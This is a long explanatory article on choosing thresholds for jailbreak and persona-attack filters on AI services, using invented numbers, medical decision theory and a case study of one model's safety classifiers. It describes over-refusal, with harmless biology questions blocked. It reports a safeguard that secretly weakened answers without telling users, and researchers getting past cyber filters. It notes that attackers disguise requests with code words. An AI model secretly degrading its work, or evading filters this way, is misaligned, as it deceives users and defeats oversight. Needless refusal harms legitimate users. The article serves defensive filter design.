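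Halving the 10% false-alarm rate on role-play would raise overall precision from 7.7% to 13.3%, a much larger gain than removing every false alarm on other conversations. The rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half of the role-play flags to be right. Even then, overall precision would be only 33%, because the 900 false alarms on other conversations would remain.

Pollanen describes a similar problem in criminal justice. Suppose heavier policing gives innocent people in one group more arrests and other recorded risk factors. A tool that counts those factors will then flag more of them by mistake, even if both groups commit crimes equally often. In Pollanen's example, with 3% of each group reoffending, 64% of high-risk labels are right in the less policed group and 11% in the more policed one. Role-players face a comparable problem with a filter that reacts to assigned identities and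 instructions to stay in character, because their legitimate prompts are full of both.

### When low precision is acceptable

A filter with low precision may still be useful if its wrong flags do little harm. Precision describes how a filter performs on a particular stream of traffic. The first invented filter is right only 8.3% of the time, but it narrows a million conversations down to 10,890 that contain 90% of the attacks. If a flag only starts a slower and more careful check, most users will never notice it. That second check would need a likelihood ratio of only about 11 for half the conversations it flags to be attacks, provided that it didn't tend to make the same mistakes as the filter.

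The precision a filter needs depends on how much harm a false alarm and a missed attack would each do, so 50% is not a natural dividing line between good filters and bad ones. Axelsson based that figure on how many false alarms a security officer might tolerate, and Pollanen uses it as a familiar reference point, above which a label is more likely right than wrong. Ho and colleagues give the example that more false alarms may be justified when a bank calls a customer back before a large transfer than when routine calls are blocked. On the invented service, a filter with 50% precision that banned a user after every flag would ban about 900 innocent people a day.

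## Weighing what false alarms and missed attacks cost

Whether an operator can accept a precision of 8.3% depends on how each false alarm affects a legitimate user and what each missed attack lets through. There is little direct evidence on either. The fullest public record concerns Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. Its filters screen for requests about cyberattacks, biology and other misuse, not for personas, so its users' experience applies to persona filters only by analogy.

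### What a false alarm does to a legitimate user

A mistaken refusal denies the user an answer and often causes further problems. A novelist has to reword the request or cut the detail that set off the filter, usually without knowing which detail it was. In a game, the refusal interrupts the scene. Because the flagged passage stays in the conversation, a filter that reads the whole history may flag the next message too.

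False alarms can badly disrupt automated work. For *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous tester put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5 through Anthropic's coding tool. The filter blocked 43 of them, each time returning a software error. The tester warns that when one model hands out tasks to others, one such error can stop the whole job.

The wording of a refusal can also imply an accusation. One blocked question was about natural selection among giraffes, and the error message for blocked questions said the request "appears to violate our Usage Policy". A biology student could dismiss that, but someone writing about their own abuse might take it as a judgement on the subject or on them. There is little research on how such writers react.

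With a fallback, the user still gets an answer, but from a less capable model. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120 exam questions, so with it as the fallback, everyone would have received a reply. The loss is harder to measure in fiction. A different model may write the tyrant in a different voice, and someone who has played opposite that character for a month will probably notice, even if the prose is just as good.

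Whether users get a fallback can depend on where they use the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the company's own apps automatically switch to the older model and tell the user. The programming interface blocks flagged requests by default, and developers have to turn the fallback on. A companion app built on another company's model may therefore refuse a request that that company's own apps would have answered.

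A warning interrupts the user and hints at suspicion, but it leaves the answer intact. Account action does far more harm. A banned user loses saved characters and old conversations, and can't get them back by rewording a prompt.

Any of these responses may drive people away. Suppose each of the 9,990 daily false alarms on the invented service led to a refusal for a different person, and one in a hundred of those people left (a rate that is also invented). The service would lose about 100 legitimate users a day. An operator could measure the real rate by checking whether wrongly flagged users come back less often than similar users the filter didn't flag.

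Filters can also have drawbacks for people they never flag. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to reduce false alarms. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private reasoning tests on the model because of this rule. People whose role-play is sexual or draws on their own lives have at least as much reason as the foundation to object to their conversations being stored.

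### Who gets the false alarms

In the exam test, the filter blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. It blocked all 15 in high-school biology, 9 of 15 in college chemistry and 8 of 15 in college medicine. It blocked 11 of 15 in virology, fewer than in high-school biology, even though virology was presumably a subject it was meant to cover. With so few questions per subject, chance could explain the difference between virology and biology, but not the difference between biology and philosophy. The overall rate of 36% is therefore a poor guide to how often the filter would block a philosopher or a biology teacher.

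For a persona filter, the people in the biology teacher's position are probably writers of dark or sexual fiction, though the evidence is indirect. Violence and sex were among the most common topics in the false alarms that Xin and colleagues found. A few heavy users also produced most of the fiction in WildChat, so a filter that wrongly flags fiction would repeatedly interrupt the same people.

Neither finding shows how often filters stop people who are writing about abuse or exploring their sexuality, compared with other writers. An operator could measure this by recording the subject of each confirmed false alarm and comparing the mix of subjects with that in a random sample of legitimate role-play. If stories about abuse made up 2% of the role-play and 20% of the false alarms, the filter would be wrongly flagging them at ten times the average rate.

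### What a missed attack costs

A missed persona attack does harm only if the model complies. At the 15% success rate seen in the Italian exercise, about 15 of the 100 attacks the invented service misses each day would succeed. The number could be higher, because the attacks that get past a filter may be better made than the rest.

By the same reasoning, the model would have refused about 765 of the 900 attacks the filter catches each day. The filter therefore prevents about 135 successful attacks a day and raises 9,990 false alarms, or 74 for each successful attack it prevents.

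The harm from a successful attack also depends on whether the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. Anthropic starts from this point in a draft framework for rating cyber jailbreaks. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools goes into the lowest of five bands, whatever its other features. Each band is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

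One of the framework's examples is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw that month, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it then would have received a higher rating. A jailbreak that produced the same reply today would get the lowest rating, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

By this test, many missed persona attacks do little harm. Most of the well-known jailbreak prompts found in WildChat had names such as NsfwGPT. Someone who wants an explicit scene can get one from an open-weight model or a service for adult fiction, so the main harm is that it breaks the operator's rules. Missing an attack that produces a complete method for making a poison is more serious, especially if the model corrects the mistakes a beginner would make when following instructions found online.

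The test works less well when the person at risk is the user or someone the user knows. If a character coaches a suicidal user in methods of self-harm, the harm is just as great even if another chatbot would have done the same. The same is true of a sexual story about a real classmate. A framework written for cyberattacks need not cover these cases, but an operator of a role-play service will encounter them.

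Rare disasters make the average harm from a missed attack very hard to estimate from experience. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one successful attack in 10,000 does a million times as much harm as each of the others, and so accounts for 99% of the total. With 15 successes a day, the service would see one such attack about every 22 months. An operator could read every successful attack for a year, find nothing serious, and underestimate the average harm by a factor of about 100. Estimates of the worst cases have to come from experts who test what the model can do, because the service's logs will probably contain no such cases.

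### How Anthropic set and reset Fable 5's filters

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same underlying model, but it offers Mythos 5 only to vetted users. Anthropic thought the model could give attackers help they couldn't get elsewhere, so it fitted Fable 5 with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using Claude's answers to train a competing model). When a filter flagged a request, the older Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic set the filters so cautiously that most biology and chemistry requests fell back to Opus 4.8. It reported fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions.

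The 5% figure includes both correct and wrong flags, so it is not a false-positive rate. It also counts a session once, however many of its requests the filters flagged. If every session had ten requests and flags were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.5% of requests. The 0.03% reported in news coverage the same week doesn't contradict the 5%, because it is a share of traffic and refers to a separate safeguard that users couldn't see.

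That safeguard applied to requests for help with building advanced language models. The programmer Willison (2026) quoted the original system card, which said the safeguard would make Fable 5's answers less effective without telling the user, for example by altering the prompt, rather than fall back to another model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic, the safeguard would have weakened up to 30% of their answers. AI developers probably send more than an average share, so the true proportion was probably lower, but still far above 0.03%.

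Researchers and developers objected within hours. Goldman (2026) explained in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that users could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. A day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged requests about biology did.

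The company hid the safeguard partly to limit false alarms. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, it explained that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it, whereas the company could aim an invisible one more narrowly and so raise very few false alarms. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives as the company refined its filters. Making the safeguard visible therefore probably replaced a few errors that nobody could detect with a larger number that users could see. This still seems better for legitimate users, because someone who knows about an error can try another model or complain.

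Other complaints involved requests on harmless topics. The developer Osmani listed requests that had gone to Opus for no good reason, including one for a statistics calculator for clinical trial data. Goldman reported that even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

Then a missed attack led to the model's suspension. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past the cyber filters, and on 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Users got the model back on 1 July.

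The attack seems to have done little harm. Anthropic tested eight other models, some much weaker than Fable 5, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but it does name the models. The company still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. Because of this miss, legitimate users lost the model for almost three weeks and then got more false alarms. An operator has to consider how regulators and the press will react to a miss, as well as the harm it does.

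The biology filter became less strict on 7 August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Staff rewrote the rules for what the filter should flag, describing harmless uses in more detail, then asked experts for comments, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the filter. Fable 5 could now help with everyday health questions and school biology, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Opus 5.

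The 85% roughly indicates how broad the original filter was. If those requests should be let through, at most 15% of the original biology fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic still wanted to stop in August. But most of the others were not mistakes under the launch rules, because the company had chosen to block almost all biology until it could build a more precise filter. Anthropic says the retrained filter still generally flags harmful and dual-use research, but a fall in fallbacks can't show whether it now misses more attacks.

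Anthropic took two months to relax the biology filter and a day to reverse its policy on hidden limits. This may be mostly because retraining a filter is harder than announcing a policy change, but the people who objected to the hidden limits were also prominent researchers with large audiences. People who write privately about abuse or sex are unlikely to protest in public when a filter stops them, so an operator that judges false alarms by the number of complaints will probably underestimate the false alarms these users face.

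The right balance between false alarms and missed attacks can change with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports that the model's cyber filters raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch. They were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5, because Anthropic wanted a wider safety margin for a model with stronger cyber skills. A persona filter could likewise be more lenient on a model that has little information an attacker could use.

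### What fallbacks did to benchmark scores

Independent tests give a rough measure of how much Fable 5's flags hinder people in the affected fields. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI scored the model twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the questions Fable 5's filters blocked and once with every blocked question counted as a failure.

| Vals AI test | Blocked questions answered by Opus 4.8 | Blocked questions counted as failures |
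|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall score) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The GPQA scores with and without the fallback differ by 37.6 percentage points, the share of questions that the filters blocked and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. A scientist whose software didn't use the fallback would have lost more than a third of the available correct answers. With the fallback, Fable 5 came second on the test. The overall index barely changed, so anyone who looked only at that average would have missed almost all of this loss.

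The loss from a fallback is clearer on harder work. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the filters brought in Opus 4.8. The tasks with fallbacks probably weren't harder, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 24.0% of all the tasks. Fallbacks therefore seem to have lowered the pass rate on the affected tasks by about a fifth.

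These tests count correct answers, so they can't measure a broken scene or a change in a character's voice. An operator could estimate the harm to fiction by having the main model and the fallback model continue the same stories, then asking readers which version they prefer without telling them which model wrote each.

### What each response costs and protects

A fallback suits Fable 5 because the danger comes from abilities that the fallback model lacks. But many persona attacks ask for things that any model can write, such as a racist speech or a scam email, and an older model may be easier to trick. In Johnson and Kagal's tests, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected only about half as many role-play attacks as GPT-4. Before sending flagged role-play to another model, an operator should check that it refuses persona attacks at least as often as the original model does.

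The table compares the possible responses. The entries for refusals and fallbacks draw on the Fable 5 evidence, and the others are mostly judgement.

| Response to a flag | Cost of a false alarm | Protection against a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Warning with the full answer | An interruption and a hint of suspicion | Little, since the attacker still gets the content, though it may put off casual users |
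| Fallback with a notice | A weaker answer, and perhaps a change in the character's voice | Good if the fallback model lacks the dangerous knowledge, poor if any model could write the content |
| Hidden weakening of the answer | Worse work with no explanation, and distrust of other answers once users find out | Uncertain: harder for attackers to probe, but they still get a reply |
| Refusal | No answer, a broken scene and an implied accusation, and automated jobs may stop | Good for that request, but the attacker can reword it and try again |
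| Account suspension | Loss of characters, past conversations and access | Strong against persistent attackers, until they open another account |

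## Choosing a threshold from the costs

If an operator knows roughly how many false alarms it would accept to catch one attack, it can calculate where to set the threshold. Doctors do the same calculation when deciding whether to treat someone who may not have the disease.

### The treatment threshold

The doctors' rule comes from the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, derive it from the value of four outcomes: treating or not treating a patient who has the disease, and treating or not treating one who doesn't. A filter has four matching outcomes. Let *B* be the benefit of a catch, meaning how much better it is to flag an attack than to miss it. Let *C* be the cost of a false alarm, meaning how much worse it is to flag a legitimate conversation than to let it through. If *p* is the probability that a conversation is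 an attack, flagging it gains *pB* on average and loses (1 − *p*)*C*. The gain is larger when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Only the ratio of *B* to *C* matters, so the operator doesn't need to express either in money. If catching an attack is worth 20 false alarms, the operator should flag any conversation with more than a 1 in 21 (4.8%) chance of being an attack. If it is worth only 5, the threshold rises to 1 in 6 (16.7%).

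An operator can easily count the same harm twice. Elkan (2001) warns in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that people often measure different costs from different baselines without noticing. For example, an operator might record a missed attack as a loss of 20 and a caught one as a gain of 20, although both figures describe the same harm. This double counting would raise *B* to 40 and wrongly lower the threshold from 4.8% to 2.4%.

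A catch is also worth less than the full harm of a successful attack. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the harm of a disease by the share of it that treatment prevents. For a filter, the operator should multiply the harm of a successful attack by the chance that the attack would have succeeded and by the chance that the response stops it for good. Suppose 15% of attempts would succeed, as in the Italian exercise, and a refusal makes half of those attackers give up (the half is an invented figure). A catch is then worth 7.5% of the harm of a successful attack, so it is worth 20 false alarms only if a successful attack is about 267 times as bad as a false alarm.

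An operator that counts only successful attempts as attacks should leave out the 15%, because its definition of an attack already accounts for it. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe the same mistake in medicine, where doctors sometimes define a disease by the event they are trying to prevent, such as a second blood clot.

### Turning a score into a probability

The rule uses the probability that a conversation is an attack, but a filter produces a score. The score can be used as that probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 5% of conversations scoring 0.05 are attacks, and likewise for other scores.

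Scores from guard models (language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe) often aren't calibrated. *TWGuard* (2026) uses the probability of the first token in the guard model's answer as its score. That probability measures how strongly the model favours a word, which may not match how often the model is right. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models and found them overconfident, with several assigning more than 90% confidence to most of their predictions. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard distinguished harmful from harmless very well, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 34.9 percentage points. Newer models may be better calibrated.

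Training data are another source of error. Developers often train classifiers on equal numbers of attacks and legitimate prompts, so a score of 0.5 means "as likely as not" only in a world where half of all prompts are attacks. Elkan proved a formula for correcting this, and Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, use the same correction for medical predictions. It is simplest in odds. If π<sub>0</sub> is the share of attacks in the training data and π is the real prevalence, then

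corrected odds = odds from the score × [π / (1 − π)] ÷ [π<sub>0</sub> / (1 − π<sub>0</sub>)]

With balanced training data, the last bracket is 1. A score of 0.99 is odds of 99 to 1. The invented service has 999 legitimate conversations for every attack, so the corrected odds of an attack are 99 to 999, a probability of 9.0%.

Instead of adjusting the scores, the operator can move the threshold, which has the same effect, as *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes. The table gives the right threshold for a filter that was trained on balanced data and whose scores are otherwise accurate.

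| A catch is worth | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 0.1% | Prevalence 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 false alarms | 0.952 | 0.995 | 0.9995 |
| 20 false alarms | 0.832 | 0.980 | 0.998 |
| 100 false alarms | 0.497 | 0.909 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 false alarms | 0.090 | 0.500 | 0.909 |

At a prevalence of 0.1%, an operator that leaves the threshold at 0.5 is acting as if catching one jailbreak justified about 1,000 false alarms. A threshold of 0.5 is a common default, but *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found that it was often a poor choice even on the benchmark's own test prompts, where two guard models did best at about 0.1. That result depends on the mix of prompts in the test, so it doesn't support using 0.1 on a live service.

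Most of the thresholds in the table are close to 1, which is a problem for overconfident models. If a filter scores both attacks and dark stories at 0.99 or higher, the operator has only the range between 0.99 and 1 to separate them.

The correction assumes that only the number of attacks has changed, and that attacks and legitimate prompts otherwise resemble those in the training data. This assumption fails when a filter trained on plain questions is used on a role-play service, and it can fail when the training data is synthetic. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) tested the correction on five public datasets unrelated to AI filters. The correction worked when developers had balanced the data by discarding common examples, but not when they had created rare examples by blending existing ones. Blending changes what the rare examples look like as well as how many there are. Attacks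 written by a language model might cause the same problem in a persona filter.

The more dependable repair is to refit the scores to labelled examples that the classifier didn't see in training. In Liu's tests, this cut the average calibration error of the models trained on blended examples from 0.061 to 0.021. Flores and colleagues point out that the score has to be right only around the threshold, so an operator with few known attacks can use a simpler check. If catching an attack is worth 20 false alarms, reviewers can read 1,000 conversations that score very close to the threshold and check that about 48 are attacks. If they find 48, the true share is probably between 3.6% and 6.3%. If they find 10, the threshold is too low. This check doesn't require an estimate of prevalence.

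### Net benefit and decision curves

The threshold rule applies to one conversation at a time. To judge a whole filter, an operator can add up its catches and subtract its false alarms, after converting the false alarms into the same unit. Vickers and Elkin proposed this for medical tests in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). In the notation used here,

net benefit = (caught attacks − false alarms × *C*/*B*) / *N*

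where *N* is the number of conversations screened. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare *C*/*B* to an exchange rate. A wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars has to convert one into the other before working out the profit.

The hypothetical filter catches 900 attacks a day and raises 9,990 false alarms, so it breaks even when a catch is worth 11.1 false alarms. If a catch is worth 20, the false alarms cancel out about 500 catches, and the filter does as much good as one that caught 400 attacks with no false alarms. If a catch is worth 5, the false alarms cancel out 1,998 catches, more than the 900 the filter makes, and the service would be better off without it.

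A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of exchange rates, alongside the net benefit of flagging everything and of flagging nothing. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, drew one for 740 men whose doctors had recommended a prostate biopsy, about a quarter of whom turned out to have cancer. Few men would refuse a biopsy at a 50% risk, because that would mean treating an unnecessary biopsy as being as bad as a missed cancer. Vickers and colleagues suggest that men might reasonably ask for one at risks between 10% and 40%, which means counting a missed cancer as 9 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy at the 10% end and 1.5 times as bad at the 40% end. A statistical model did better than testing everyone or no one across that whole range, so it was worth using even if the men chose different thresholds within it.

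The same method can compare thresholds. Suppose the operator could also run the invented filter at a stricter threshold, which catches 500 attacks with 500 false alarms, or at a looser one, which catches 970 with 99,900. The table gives each option's net benefit in attacks per day, not divided by *N*.

| A catch is worth | Strict | Original | Loose | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 false alarms | 400 | −1,098 | −19,010 | −198,800 |
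| 20 false alarms | 475 | 400 | −4,025 | −48,950 |
| 100 false alarms | 495 | 800 | −29 | −8,990 |
| 1,000 false alarms | 500 | 890 | 870 | 1 |
| 10,000 false alarms | 500 | 899 | 960 | 900 |

If one catch is worth 20 false alarms, the original threshold is better than no filter, but the strict threshold is better than both. Moving from strict to original gains 400 catches and adds about 9,490 false alarms, or about 24 for each extra catch. The break-even figure of 11.1 is an average over all the flags, so it doesn't show how many more false alarms per catch the last flags bring. An operator choosing between thresholds should look at the false alarms per extra catch.

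If the original threshold were the only one available, the filter would be worth using as long as catching one jailbreak was worth between 11 and about 9,890 false alarms. Below that range the operator should flag nothing, and above it the operator should flag everything. Pauker and Kassirer described two similar limits for medical tests in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor who thinks disease very unlikely should neither test nor treat, and one who thinks it very likely should treat without testing. The test is useful only between those limits.

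Operators can misuse a decision curve by using it to decide how many false alarms a catch is worth. If a filter performs best when a catch is worth 500 false alarms, that is no evidence that a catch is worth 500. Vickers and colleagues call this "a frequent and fundamental misunderstanding" and advise deciding what range of values is reasonable before looking at the curve.

### Expected cost in intrusion detection

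Computer security researchers reached much the same method by adding up costs instead of benefits. In Ulvila and Gaffney's *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (2003), the cost of a false alarm includes the time of whoever responds and the inconvenience to users while the system slows down. With that cost as the unit, and correct decisions costing nothing, the expected cost per item is

*f*(1 − π) + (*B*/*C*) × π(1 − *d*)

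The first term is the cost of false alarms and the second is the cost of misses. On the invented service, with a catch worth 20 false alarms, having no filter costs the equivalent of 20,000 false alarms a day. The original filter costs 11,990, from 9,990 false alarms and 100 misses at 20 each. The saving of 8,010 is the filter's net benefit of about 400 catches, multiplied by 20. The two methods therefore always rank filters the same way.

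Ulvila and Gaffney applied their cost analysis to test traffic that imitated an Air Force base, with 43 attempted intrusions in 660,000 network sessions a day. They assumed that a missed intrusion cost 500 times as much as a false alarm. Of a detector's five settings, the one with the lowest cost caught 72% of intrusions and raised alarms on 0.015% of harmless sessions. It would catch about 31 intrusions and raise 99 false alarms a day, so roughly three-quarters of its alarms would be wrong. Counting each false alarm as 1, it would cut the daily cost from 21,500 with no detector to about 6,100.

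They conclude that nobody should judge a detector by its AUROC or its false-positive rate alone, and they consider Axelsson's target inadequate too. But security officers do have limited patience for false alarms, as Axelsson recognized, and a cost formula can easily leave that out. If officers start ignoring alarms, the formula's 72% detection rate no longer holds.

### Setting a false-positive budget instead

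An operator can choose a threshold without estimating how harmful each kind of error is. It can pick the highest false-positive rate it will accept and set the threshold as low as that limit allows, which catches as many attacks as possible.

*ConformalGuard* (2026) argues for controlling false positives this way because they create most of the analysts' work when attacks are rare. A budget is also easier to set, because the operator needs a good sample of legitimate conversations but no examples of attacks, estimate of prevalence or agreement on how much harm a miss does. The false-positive rate may still exceed the budget on live traffic, which is a separate problem. A budget suits a service whose reviewers have a fixed number of hours. A team that can read 1,000 flags a day could just keep up with the strict threshold on the invented service, and it couldn't read more however valuable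 each catch was.

However, a fixed false-positive budget implies a limit on how many false alarms an operator will accept per extra attack caught, and that limit changes with prevalence. An operator that stays at the strict threshold's false-positive rate of 0.05% is declining to accept 24 more false alarms for each additional attack caught. If attacks became ten times as common, relaxing the threshold to the original setting would catch 4,000 more attacks a day for about 9,400 more false alarms, or 2.4 per attack. An operator that kept the same budget would be turning down a much better tradeoff, probably without knowing it.

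Other common ways of setting a threshold also imply how many false alarms a catch is worth. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses two. The first maximises the Youden index, which is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, class this index as a measure of accuracy rather than usefulness. On the invented service, maximising it treats one catch as worth 999 false alarms, because it gives a percentage point of 1,000 attacks the same weight as a percentage point of 999,000 legitimate conversations. The second sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example, so that the filter misses none of them. This treats a catch as worth any number of false alarms, and a single odd example can determine how many legitimate users the filter interrupts.

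A cost-based threshold is better when the operator has a rough idea of prevalence and some attacks are much worse than others. A budget is better when reviewers' time is the limit or the operator has promised users a maximum error rate. An operator can also combine them by setting the threshold from the costs, then raising it if there are more flags than reviewers can read.

### Separate thresholds for severe and mild harm

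The benefit of blocking a jailbreak depends on what the attacker wants, so a single threshold will usually be too strict for some requests and too loose for others. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns the bank 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it is above about 2%.

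Suppose that 2,000 of the invented service's million daily conversations touch on subjects such as poisons or explosives, and that 20 of these are persona attacks. In the other 980 attacks, users ask for mild breaches of policy, such as explicit scenes on a service that forbids them. Suppose also that catching a dangerous attack is worth 1,000 false alarms and catching a mild one is worth 5. The rule then gives a threshold probability of 0.1% for conversations on dangerous subjects and 16.7% for all others.

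One in a hundred conversations on dangerous subjects is an attack, so the probability of an attack is already above 0.1% before the filter runs. Without a filter, the operator should treat all 2,000 as suspect. The filter's job in this group is to identify conversations safe enough to let through.

Suppose that the loose threshold catches 19 of the 20 dangerous attacks and flags 30% of the legitimate conversations in the group, or 594. The operator uses it there and uses the strict threshold for all other conversations:

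| Invented service, one day | Dangerous attacks caught | Mild attacks caught | False alarms | Net value, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold for all | 10 | 490 | 500 | 11,950 |
| Original threshold for all | 18 | 882 | 9,990 | 12,420 |
| Loose threshold for all | 19 | 951 | 99,900 | −76,145 |
| Loose for dangerous subjects, strict for the rest | 19 | 490 | 1,090 | 20,360 |

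With two thresholds, the operator catches one more dangerous attack than with the original threshold and raises about a ninth as many false alarms. It also misses nearly 400 more mild attacks, but it has decided that catching those is not worth the interruptions.

The example assumes that the operator can tell which conversations are about dangerous subjects, but attackers have a reason to hide the subject, for instance with code words like the food flavourings mentioned earlier. If five of the 20 dangerous attacks passed as harmless stories and were checked against only the strict threshold, the net value would fall to about 18,100, still well above the value of any single threshold. The arrangement is hardest on crime writers, because nearly a third of legitimate conversations about poisons would set off the filter. This is acceptable only if the response is mild enough that a false alarm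 there does no more harm than one elsewhere.

A filter may also detect some kinds of attack better than others. Ulvila and Gaffney suggest measuring detection and false-positive rates separately for each kind. The detector in their example was worst at spotting attempts to overwhelm a network with traffic and much better at spotting probes for weaknesses. A persona filter that recognised requests for sexual content well but disguised chemistry requests poorly would need a different threshold for each, even if the two were equally harmful.

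### Objections to pricing the errors

Nobody can confidently say how much it is worth to stop a catastrophe that has never happened. Ulvila and Gaffney think that replacing a single estimate of the costs with a range of probabilities would give similar results, since only the average matters. But this helps little when the average depends on a guess. If an operator is 99% sure that a catch is worth 20 false alarms, but sees a 1% chance that it is worth a million, the average is about 10,000. Under the rule, the operator of the invented service would then flag anything with at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an attack.

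Separating conversations by subject helps, because the million then applies only to conversations that could plausibly lead to a disaster. Within that group, an operator might reasonably replace the formula with a minimum detection rate, set by people who have tested what the model can do. Every threshold still implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

For less extreme harms, the operator can report results for a range of exchange rates between catches and false alarms. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* recommends this because the exchange rate is subjective. Of the three thresholds compared earlier, the original is best whenever a catch is worth between 24 and about 1,280 false alarms. Two colleagues who value a catch at 50 and 500 false alarms would therefore choose the same threshold. If their estimates were 10 and 50, they would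 choose different ones and would have to resolve their disagreement or gather more evidence.

Users may also disagree with the operator. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term to the medical rule for how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment. A patient who weighs them three times as heavily has a threshold three times as high. Suppose the operator of the invented service thinks a catch is worth 30 false alarms, but its role-players think a false alarm is three times as bad as the operator does. The role-players therefore think a catch is worth only 10 false alarms. The operator would choose the original threshold, but by the role-players' weighting it is worse than no filter.

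A patient who risks an unnecessary biopsy is also the one who might have cancer, so it makes sense to let the patient choose. But a novelist interrupted by a filter is rarely the person it protects, which is a reason not to let either side alone decide how to weigh false alarms against missed jailbreaks. Publishing the ratio used to weigh them would at least let users see what the operator has assumed. Where the harm would fall mainly on the user, as with an explicit scene an adult has requested, the user's own view should count for much more.

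The calculations also treat the number of attacks as fixed, but attackers respond to filters. Suppose the original filter deters enough people that attempts fall from 1,000 a day to 200. It now catches 180 attacks and still raises about 10,000 false alarms. If a catch is worth 20 false alarms, those false alarms offset about 500 catches, so the filter's net benefit appears to be −320. An operator that trusted this figure would switch the filter off, and the other 800 daily attempts would return. The filter actually cuts the attempts that reach the model from 1,000 a day to 20, so its true net benefit is about 980 − 500 = 480.

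Persistent attackers cause the opposite error. If 100 people each send ten versions of the same request, and the filter has an independent 90% chance of catching each version, the log will show about 900 catches, but about 65 of the 100 people will have got at least one version through. Counting attackers instead of prompts gives a more accurate value for *B*.

Prevalence can also jump when a new jailbreak spreads online. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) compares this kind of change to an outbreak of disease, during which a classifier's diagnoses should change even if patients' symptoms are the same. With a filter trained on balanced data, a score of 0.98 means a 4.7% chance of an attack when prevalence is 0.1%, and a 33% chance when it is 1%. The standard corrections work only if the operator knows the new prevalence, which it usually won't in the first days after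 a jailbreak starts to spread.

An operator that isn't sure whether an alarm is real can sometimes wait before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* also deals with rare attackers and many false alarms, and works out how long to watch a user after an alarm before acting. In simulations, a simple version of this waiting policy did better than acting after a fixed number of alarms. Waiting suits a slow attack spread over many messages, but it doesn't help when the next reply could contain complete harmful instructions.

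## Fixing the threshold on real traffic and keeping it current

An operator that has chosen a false-positive budget has to find the score that meets it. Operators usually run the filter on a sample of legitimate conversations, called the calibration data, and sort them by score. For a budget of 1%, the threshold is the score that only 1% of them exceed. The operator then measures the false-positive rate on a separate sample, because the threshold was chosen to make the rate 1% on the calibration data, and the rate on new traffic may differ.

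The method works well when both samples are large and come from the same traffic. In *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026), a threshold set for a 0.1% false-positive rate on 59,706 legitimate card payments gave a rate of 0.1005% on another 139,315 payments.

### How few conversations set the threshold

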